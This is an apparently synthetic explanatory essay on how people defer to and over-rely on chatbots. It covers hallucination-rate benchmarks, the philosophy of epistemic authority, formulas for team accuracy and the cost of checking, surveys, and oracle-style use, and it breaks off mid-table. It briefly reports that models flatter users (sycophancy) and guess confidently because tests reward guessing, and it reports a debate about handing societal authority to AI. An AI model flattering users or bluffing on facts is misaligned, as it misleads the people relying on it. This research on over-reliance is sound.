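# Treating a Chatbot as a Superintelligence: Deference, Checking and Over-Reliance in Human-AI Teams

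## What it means to treat a chatbot as a superintelligence

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. People consult them about work, study and private decisions, and some come to regard the chatbot as a mind that knows better than they do and whose answers need little or no checking. Researchers in psychology, computer science and management study the effects of this attitude, mostly under the name of over-reliance.

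A hypothetical engineer is preparing a fuel budget and needs the higher heating value of coal coke, which is the heat that a given weight of the fuel releases when it burns. She asks a chatbot for the figure in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and it replies "28.0 million Btu per short ton". The answer is in the format she requested and has no hedge, so she copies it into the budget. When a colleague asks where the number came from, she tells him that the chatbot knows more about fuels than either of them. The correct figure is 24.8, so her budget overstates the heat in every ton by about 13 percent. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this question and both answers to illustrate a test of what language models do when they lack a fact.

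Her remark to the colleague may well have been true, which is what makes the subject difficult.

### The machine, the belief and the behaviour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A chess program that can beat every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

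When someone treats a chatbot as a superintelligence, the word describes the user's belief about the system. That belief, what the system can do, and what the user does with its answers can each change independently. An update could make the engineer's chatbot better at fuel data without her noticing. She could lose faith in it and still copy its figures because the budget is due on Friday. Or she could think it cleverer than anyone she has met and still look the number up because her firm requires a source for every figure. A colleague or researcher who sees only a copied answer cannot tell whether the user copied it out of reverence or tiredness.

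### Tool, teammate, superior mind

People's beliefs about what a machine is affect how much of the work is left to them. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) finds that people in public debate describe AI as a tool, a collaborator or a competitor.

The user of a tool makes nearly all the judgements, setting the goal, deciding how to pursue it and reviewing the result. A teammate takes on some of that judgement. An engineer and a chatbot might each propose a heating value and work out why their values differ, with the engineer making the final decision. Margaryan traces the idea of partnership to 1960, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined a "symbiosis" of people and computers. In his version, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work.

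Margaryan's essay uses "competitor" for a machine that displaces people, and includes fears of superintelligence in that category. A user who treats a chatbot as a superior mind also ranks the machine above herself, but she welcomes its help. Her role is reduced to asking the question and carrying out the answer. Oracle use, in which someone asks a chatbot to decide a subjective personal question, extends this to private life.

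Margaryan accepts only the tool picture. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on what it does, and that present machines can't do these things. But her argument is about agency, and the engineer's problem is about competence. A pocket calculator has no intentions, yet it is better at long division than the engineer, and she is right to rely on its answers. She could also consider the chatbot a mere tool and still copy its mistakes.

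Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, find that "tool" and "teammate" are both poor mental models for a chatbot. People expect a traditional tool to work or not to work, whereas a chatbot "sometimes gets it right". That feels more like a co-worker, so users start to judge it as they would a person, and are then surprised when it fails in different places than a person would. Treating a chatbot as a superintelligence has the same problem in a stronger form, because it leads users to expect no failures worth looking for.

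### The vocabulary of reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to do well. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The engineer trusts the chatbot when she feels no need to doubt it, and she relies on it when she puts 28.0 into the budget. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because trust only guides the intention to rely. A wish to save time or effort can lead someone to rely on a system they trust much less.

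Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or more generally relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to reject it. Under-reliance is the opposite failure. The engineer would have under-relied if the chatbot had answered 24.8 and she had rejected that for a half-remembered 26. Both mistakes reduce accuracy, so a warning that only makes people reject more answers may replace one mistake with the other.

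Deference means replacing one's own judgement with the AI's. An override is a final answer that differs from the AI's advice. Verification means checking an answer independently of the system that gave it, for example by consulting a published table of heating values rather than asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss problems the aid fails to flag, as when a pharmacist passes a dangerous prescription because the software raised no alarm. Cognitive offloading is handing a task to a tool while still judging the result oneself, as when a shopkeeper adds up the day's takings on a calculator and notices that the total is absurd. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for cases where someone instead adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, as if it were their own reasoning. Calibration is how closely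 someone's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 80 percent sure of each of ten predictions gets about eight right.

Measuring reliance takes more care than it might seem to, because a user who gives the same answer as the chatbot may have held that answer all along. Experimenters therefore often ask for an answer before the advice and again after it. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, they can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer or, where the answer is a number, compute the "weight of advice". This is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

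weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the engineer had guessed 20, seen advice of 28 and settled on 24, her weight of advice would be one half. If she had settled on 28, it would be one, which is full deference on that question. Weight of advice measures how far she moved but not whether she should have, so researchers studying over-reliance also need to know whether the advice was right.

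Ibrahim and colleagues also report a model in which the decision to rely on an AI depends on how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Believing that the AI is a superior mind raises the first estimate and lowers the second on every topic at once. High stakes are ordinarily a reason to check the AI's answer, but someone convinced that the AI knows better may see them as a reason to defer to it.

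### Where the belief is right, and where it misleads

Considerable evidence supports the engineer's opinion of her chatbot. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and helped to solve long-open problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof checker Lean and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As recently as January, Saßmannshausen and Wagener cited a success rate below 2 percent on FrontierMath, but that figure is for models from 2024, and anyone who still relies on it will badly underestimate current ones.

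Bostrom's definition requires ability in nearly every field, however, and these systems' abilities are uneven. Saßmannshausen and Wagener use the phrase "jagged frontier" for the boundary between what a model does superbly and what it fails at. Tasks that look alike to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. In their examples, older models could write a poem in Spanish but failed when it had to be exactly 25 words long, and could give five random numbers but made mistakes when the numbers had to average ten. The next release may close gaps like these, but users still can't see the boundary and it keeps moving, so experience with one model is an unreliable guide to the next.

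The newest models are uneven in other ways. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He sums this up as very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and wisdom is on Bostrom's list. This is one commentator's view, though he reports that most of the feedback on the model was also negative.

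Missing facts are the unevenness that matters most to the engineer, and here there are measurements. Jackson and colleagues built their test, AA-Omniscience, at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It consists of short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering, hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The models get no search engine or other tool. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. A separate model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For the coke question "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect, and an admission of not being certain counts as not attempted. From these counts comes what the company calls the hallucination rate:

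hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. It measures how often the model guesses wrong when it could have given a partial answer or none.

In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it. Three weeks earlier, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

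The 59 percent is a share of the questions the model didn't get right, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the other 42, which is between four and five wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. If it gave wrong answers to half the questions it didn't get right, it must have got about 65 right and 17 wrong.

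| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Of these three, Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra is similar. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate on the test, but Astra gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. So a user can be correct that the chatbot can supply more facts than any person they know, and the answer they get can still be a guess.

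These results are for hard questions with the tools switched off. An engineer whose chatbot looked the figure up online would probably run a smaller risk. The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions. On the newer set, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 percent and its successor's was 59 percent. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's rate also rose, from 4 percent for Argon to 11 percent for Carbon, although Carbon was more accurate.

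Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the guessing to how developers test their models. Most tests count only right answers, so a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank. Jackson and colleagues also found that general ability poorly predicted factual reliability among the models of 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leaders on general tasks, beat several more capable models when wrong answers counted against the score. Strong mathematical ability is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid guessing when it lacks a heating value.

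### Why the wording gives nothing away

A person who half remembers a number will often slow down, round it off or say they are not sure, which helps the listener judge how reliable it is. These cues are imperfect because some people bluff, but they are useful enough that most of us rely on them without thinking.

Chatbot prose removes much of that cue. A language model produces facts and fabrications by the same process, picking likely words one after another, and both can read equally smoothly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, and cannot yet reliably express how uncertain an answer is. They add that models imitate experts' citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, so readers mistake polish for reliability. For example, the correct reply to the coke question is a bare "24.8", while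 the wrong one has its unit written out and, if anything, looks more careful.

A user's own experience can make over-reliance worse. People find it easiest to judge a chatbot on subjects they know, or on tasks where a mistake is immediately obvious, as when a program will not run. If it does well there, they may also trust it on subjects where they could not spot a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues write that general-purpose systems encourage an "illusion of universal competence", and cite research in which people struggled to predict from a model's successes in one domain how well it would perform in another.

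An admission of ignorance is informative, but how much a user can infer from its absence depends on the model. Of the test answers that were either right or wrong, about 96% of Gemini 4 Argon's were right, compared with about 79% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A user cannot tell from the wording of a single reply which of these accuracy rates applies. Pressing the chatbot does not help much either, because models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. An engineer who typed that the value was surely about 28 might get her own number back.

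## When deferring to a better reasoner makes sense in theory

Suppose the engineer with the fuel budget knew that her chatbot was right about fuels more often than she was. She would still have to decide what to do with her own opinion when they disagreed. Philosophers have studied this problem for human experts under the name "epistemic authority", where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.

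### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski gives the most demanding answer, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Under the pre-emption thesis she defends in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. I still have those other reasons, but they no longer count towards what I should believe. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket.

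Under her main test, the engineer may treat someone as an authority if, in her honest best judgment, she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting that person's belief than by working the matter out herself. Under an alternative version, the adopted belief must be more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she works out herself.

Raz's argument for complete deference rests on track records. In a made-up example, the engineer and the chatbot each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about fuels. She gets 70 right, the chatbot gets 90, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 63 questions, only the chatbot on 27, only the engineer on 7, and neither on 3, so they disagree on 34. If she always sides with the chatbot, she gets 90 right. If she gives her own view some weight, and so sticks to it in half of the disagreements with no skill at choosing which half, she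 gets 80.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts an experiment that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. A green light flashes on 75 percent of trials and a red one on the rest, and the subject predicts each flash. People tend to predict green about 75 percent of the time, so with no insight into the sequence they would be right on only 62.5 percent of trials. Rats predict green every time and are right on 75 percent.

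*Preemptive Authority*, by Grundmann, defends pre-emption on different grounds. Grundmann imagines a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, two events need not be either simultaneous or not simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had already taken such experience into account. If she adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from a judgement she considers better than her own. The argument works only if she has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has strayed outside the subject, or that the same evidence supports several reasonable answers.

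The condition about evidence often fails with a chatbot. The engineer may know that her supplier's coke arrives wet, which lowers the heat in each ton. The chatbot can't take that into account unless she types it in or the chatbot can find it in her files.

### Lackey's objections and the replies

Jennifer Lackey thinks nobody should treat an expert this way. A woman brought up among white supremacists may judge, as conscientiously as she can, that her elders are the best guides to the truth. By Zagzebski's tests, it would then be rational for her to believe whatever they teach. And if a trusted pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men, they can't use the evidence that would show he is wrong, because deferring to him means setting that evidence aside.

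Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient can trust his belief that this is a bad idea more than his belief that the doctor is an authority, and so stop treating her as one. Lackey answers that the patient is still weighing the doctor's advice against everything else he knows, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out.

She also thinks that the track record argument proves less than it seems to. Someone who considers all their reasons, but follows the expert every time because the expert's word outweighs the rest, would score as well as someone who sets their own reasons aside. Someone who follows the expert except when they know the expert is wrong would score better. Suppose the engineer overrides the chatbot only on the four of the hundred questions where she feels certain, and she is right on three of them. She ends up with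 92 right answers, two more than the chatbot.

Grundmann concedes part of this. In his version, the expert's word displaces only the reasons that fall within the expert's field. The layperson can still notice that other experts disagree, that the claim contradicts itself, or that it conflicts with another discipline. But he denies that sounding absurd is a good reason to reject a claim. Adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator would let it stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be close to nothing, so if they rejected expert answers for sounding wrong, they would reject this correct one.

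In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) points out that the objection about white supremacists applies only if an authority is whoever a person takes to be one. If an authority must really be in a better position to know, the elders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authority. He also describes a middle position, on which pre-emption is sensible when the layperson has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

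For the engineer, much depends on how often she is right when she feels certain. Lackey's policy beats complete deference if she is right on three of her four overrides, but if she is right on only one, she finishes with 88 and should have left the chatbot's answers alone. Philosophy can't establish how accurate her overrides are.

### The novice's problem

Deferring to the better reasoner also requires knowing who that is. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, but who doesn't know enough to judge their claims directly. Goldman suggests looking at how each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

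Several of these clues become weaker with a chatbot. It can argue fluently for a wrong answer as well as a right one. A second chatbot may agree only because it makes the same mistake, which is a larger problem in groups. Benchmark scores are a kind of credential, but high marks in mathematics are weak evidence of skill with fuel data. The companies that sell chatbots have an interest in satisfied customers, and sycophancy can please a customer without helping her.

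The remaining way to judge a better reasoner is by its track record. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted night. The engineer can similarly check a sample of the chatbot's heating values against a published table. This gives her evidence of how reliable the chatbot is on heating values, but less evidence of how reliable it is on other subjects, such as tax law.

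Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers and weighing their word as evidence, much as jurors weigh the testimony of expert witnesses. A good adviser explains, listens and answers questions, and Lackey thinks novices can often tell who does this well even when they can't tell who is right. This test works less well for chatbots, which produce clear and patient explanations whether or not their answers are correct.

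### Whether an AI can be an authority

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems might count as "artificial epistemic authorities", citing Rico Hauswald's 2025 paper of that name. Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, while others require only that it be in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. Lange prefers the second kind because he finds it obvious that people already use AI systems as authorities. Zagzebski's theory also leaves room for this, since, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, her authorities can be objects or even strategies.

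Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from an ethics institute at the University of Zurich, they allow AI at most a "weak authority" in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. This lack of accountability is a good reason to want a named person behind an important answer, but it doesn't make the answer less likely to be true. An engineer who only wants the heating value doesn't need to decide whether the AI is an expert or an authority.

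Lange thinks that pre-emption is more dangerous with AI than with people. A system's successes can persuade users that it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an opaque diagnosis may also get no reasons in return. He therefore treats an AI's output as one reason among others. In practice, his rule is to defer by default to a system with an established advantage, and to hold back in four situations:

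- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange's advice is very close to Grundmann's, although Grundmann defends pre-emption and Lange rejects it. Both say a layperson should go along with a proven authority unless something specific counts against it. Lange adds that few current systems easily meet his standard. He thinks narrow tools come closest, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical testing and give doctors a way to question odd results. A general chatbot has no single field in which anyone could test it that way.

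### The accuracy of a team

A simple formula shows what a person adds to an AI, or takes away. Let q be the probability that the AI is right. Let a be the probability that the final answer is right when the AI is right, and r the probability that it is right when the AI is wrong. Then:

team accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·r

Someone who defers completely accepts every answer, right or wrong, so a = 1, r = 0, and the team's accuracy is q, the same as the chatbot's alone. The engineer who stuck to her own view in half of the disagreements had q = 0.9, a = 0.85 and r = 0.35, which gives a team accuracy of 0.80. When she overrode the chatbot only when she was certain, a was about 0.99 and r was 0.3, which gives 0.92.

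For the team to beat the AI, the wrong answers that the person rescues must outnumber the right answers that she spoils:

(1 − q)·r > q·(1 − a)

Improving on an AI's answers gets harder as the AI gets better, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, someone who spoils one in twenty of its right answers must correct more than 45 percent of its wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. If it is right 99 percent of the time, someone who spoils one right answer in a hundred must correct 99 percent of the wrong ones to break even.

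There is therefore a reasonable case for accepting a very accurate system's answers as they are, and it doesn't depend on revering the system. But a and r vary with the person, the task and her effort. Experimenters can estimate both by mixing wrong answers in with right ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

The formula counts every mistake as equally bad and treats attention as free. The engineer has a limited afternoon, and some of her errors would cost far more than others. Let c be the cost of checking an answer, d the probability that the check catches an error if there is one, and L the loss if the error gets through. A check pays off only when the AI is wrong and the check reveals it, so it is worth making when:

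c < (1 − q)·d·L

Suppose a wrong heating value would cost her firm $2,000 and her checks catch 60 percent of errors. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, a check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60. If it is right 99 percent of the time, a check is worth up to $12. At $90 an hour for her time, she could justify spending up to forty minutes on a check in the first case and eight in the second. With $200,000 at stake, a check would be worth up to $1,200 even at 99 percent accuracy, so the importance of a question is a reason to check the chatbot's answer rather than defer to it.

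The rule assumes that checking never does harm, but a careless check of a very accurate system can be worse than no check. Suppose one check in a hundred leads her to throw out a right answer, and that this also costs $2,000. At 99 percent accuracy, these false alarms cost about $20 per check on average, more than the $12 the check would otherwise be worth.

It also takes d as fixed, and there are reasons to expect it to fall as the AI improves. Someone who finds a mistake in every twentieth answer has a reason to keep looking. Someone who has read ninety-nine good answers in a row may only skim the hundredth. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, and people who stop doing a task can lose the skill to judge it. The share of answers that are wrong and still get through is (1 − q)(1 − d):

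| AI accuracy (q) | Errors that checks catch (d) | Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 97% | 20% | 30 | 24 |
| 99% | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

The chatbot in the second row is more accurate than the one in the first, but the results are worse because the drop in the user's checking outweighs the chatbot's improvement. If a user who carefully checks a chatbot with 95 percent accuracy stops checking altogether, its accuracy must rise to 98 percent to leave her with the same number of errors. At 99 percent, she has 10 errors instead of 20 even without checking, though she would have had only 4 if she had kept checking as carefully as before.

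Less effective checks are also worth less. At 99 percent accuracy, a drop in d from 60 to 20 percent cuts the value of a check from $12 to $4. The user then has less reason to check, so they get less practice and may become worse at checking.

### How researchers measure reliance

To find out whether real users behave sensibly, researchers have to quantify their behaviour, and each of the usual measures leaves something out.

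Weight of advice is the share of the distance that someone moves from a first estimate towards the advice. It can only be calculated for numerical answers, and averaging it obscures differences between people. The average is one half if two engineers each move halfway towards the chatbot's figure, but also if one copies the figure and the other ignores it.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, therefore measured separately whether people changed their answer after seeing advice and, if so, how far. Students in their laboratory read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by a language model and some by both in turn. They estimated what share of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, and then gave a final answer. The students relied more on ChatGPT than on each other, although the advice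 was of similar quality. The source of the advice affected both whether they changed their answer and how far, but its quality affected only how far. Students therefore seem to have decided whether to listen based on who gave the advice. The extra reliance did them no harm here, since those with ChatGPT's advice improved more.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers often report the agreement rate (how often the final answer matches the AI's) or the switch rate (how often people who first disagreed with the AI adopt its answer). Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that these measures are not enough. They analysed four medical studies covering 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Doctors and AI agreed in up to 81 percent of cases, yet the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies.

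Two imaginary colleagues of the engineer show how this can happen. Ruth and Omar answer the same hundred questions she did, get the same 70 right, and then see the chatbot's answers. Each switches to the chatbot's answer on 29 of the 34 disagreements. Ruth accepts all 27 of the chatbot's corrections and gives up only 2 of the 7 answers she had right and the chatbot had wrong. Omar accepts 22 of the corrections and gives up all 7 of those right answers.

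| Measure | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the chatbot | 95% | 95% |
| Switch rate | 85% | 85% |
| Under-reliance: kept a wrong answer when the chatbot was right | 0 of 27 (0%) | 5 of 27 (19%) |
| Over-reliance: gave up a right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 2 of 7 (29%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Final answers that are right | 95 | 85 |

They have the same agreement and switch rates, although Ruth gets ten more questions right. Their rates of under-reliance and over-reliance differ because those rates depend on who was right to begin with.

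Both rates leave out the three questions on which the person and the chatbot began with the same wrong answer. Measuring them also requires people to answer before they see the advice, which may make them think harder than most users, who go straight to the chatbot. And a very accurate AI is wrong so rarely that a study of over-reliance has to ask a great many questions or plant errors. If errors are more frequent in the study than in real life, participants may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

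### Who should decide

So far the only question has been who is more likely to be right. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether being more likely to be right is enough reason to defer to a reasoner on decisions that concern a whole society.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As she describes it, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others apply Raz's track record argument on a grand scale. On this view, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong to keep those decisions in human hands. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once statistics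 show that self-driving cars are safer. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." She also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

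Amodei rejected the report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that, as in old arguments about autocracy, faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. He said the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks, while Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews where he had called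 for democratic oversight.

Amodei's distinction is useful, whatever one thinks of the quarrel. The team formula can help decide whether a driver or a car's software should brake, but it has no term for whether the people affected agreed to the arrangement or could take the decision back. The distinction is still hard to maintain in practice, because a government that lets AI complete enough of its tasks may have little left to decide.

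### The number the user doesn't have

Every calculation above starts from q, but most users, like the engineer, rarely know q for a particular question. The chatbot's stated confidence is not a reliable substitute, and benchmarks give averages over other people's questions. With $2,000 at stake and checks that catch 60 percent of errors, the AA-Omniscience results would make a check worth about $48 for an answer from Gemini 4 Argon and about $250 for one from Claude Opus 5.5.

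Her own records would also give her an average. Suppose nine in ten of her questions are unit conversions, which her chatbot gets right 99 percent of the time, and the rest are about obscure fuel properties, which it gets right 60 percent of the time. She will see that the chatbot is right about 95 percent of the time and conclude that checking any answer is worth up to $60. Checking is actually worth up to $12 for a conversion and up to $480 for an obscure property such as the heating value of coal coke.

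## What surveys and chat records show about how people consult chatbots

People who don't know how often a chatbot is right about heating values will still have an impression of how clever it is. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) surveyed 500 American users of language models for Elon University. Forty-nine percent thought the models were smarter than they were themselves, including 26 percent who thought the models were "a lot smarter". Another 18 percent thought they were about equal, roughly 20 percent thought they were smarter than the models, and 14 percent didn't know. The margin of error is about five percentage points.

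"Smarter than you are" is a much lower standard than Bostrom's definition, since a user can think a chatbot is far smarter than she is without thinking it outclasses the best physicists and diplomats. Just over half of respondents to another of Rainie's questions expected language models to surpass human intelligence in the most important ways within ten years, so presumably many of them thought this hadn't happened yet.

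People also admired the models more than they relied on them. Detailed tables from Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which Rainie directs, show that only 10 percent relied on the models "a lot" for things that were important to them, while 27 percent didn't rely on them at all. Among the roughly half of the sample who were asked about bad experiences, 33 percent said they had felt they were becoming too dependent on the model's answers, and 23 percent said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information. The second figure is probably too low, because people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

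Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, repeated the question about smartness in May 2026. This time 32 percent said "a lot smarter" and 22 percent "a little smarter". These figures aren't evidence of a rise, because all 1,000 respondents used AI for social or emotional purposes, and the question was about "AI" rather than the models each person used. The survey is more useful for comparing light and heavy users. Among people who used chatbots daily, 39 percent thought AI was a lot smarter than they were, and 66 percent trusted its information and advice completely or quite a lot. Among those who used chatbots a few times a year, the figures were 22 and 11 percent. Use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more. Even so, 39 percent of daily users said that AI sometimes seemed to agree with them too much.

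### The database in the machine

Besides admiring a chatbot, people may leave its answers unchecked because they think it looks them up. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45 percent said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28 percent said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 44 and 27 percent. About half of the public knew that AI can make things up.

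A person who believes a chatbot looks up its answers in a database doesn't have to think it is clever. But she would expect a "no entry" message if a fact were missing, so she would take a definite answer such as "28.0" as proof that the chatbot had found one. She may therefore check as little as someone who thinks the chatbot is a superior mind, and a survey about how smart people think chatbots are would not identify her. Her belief is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web, but the model still writes the reply itself and can get it wrong.

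### Confidence and effort at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 knowledge workers how much thought they put into their work with AI, and collected 936 examples of that work. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Both results suggest that someone who regards the chatbot as a superior mind would give its answers less scrutiny.

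The survey results don't show that anyone thought too little. A worker who skims an AI's summary of a routine email may have judged the risk correctly, and the researchers had no measure of whether the output was right. The survey also relies on people's accounts of their own thinking.

Interviews suggest that people hand over decisions for different reasons. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, spoke to seven heavy users, most of them students. One undergraduate sometimes let ChatGPT make entire decisions about courses and housing because she considered it rational and consistent, unlike people, whose advice might depend on when she asked. A doctoral student relied on it in social situations because he thought it was average, which was still better than he could manage. Another gave it his coursework to save energy for research, knowing the results would be worse.

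Only the undergraduate comes close to treating the chatbot as a superior mind, but all three accepted its output with little or no further thought. Seven people are too few to show how common each reason is.

### Asking an oracle

The undergraduate's questions about housing have no agreed correct answers, which makes over-reliance hard to define. Most research avoids such questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied them by looking at what people ask for. A request counts as oracle use if it seeks a verdict rather than material for the user's own judgement.

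The name comes from consultations like those at Delphi in ancient Greece. Cheng and colleagues argue that the older methods helped people partly because the answers were vague or random. A woman who tosses a coin to decide whether to move house, and feels disappointed when it lands on "stay", learns that she wanted to move. A chatbot leaves her less to work out, because it gives her a specific answer with reasons that fit her circumstances, and may favour whatever she seemed to prefer.

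Cheng and colleagues sort personal requests into four tasks. For each task, they describe an oracle role for the chatbot and an alternative that leaves the judgement with the user. The example prompts are also theirs.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
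| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

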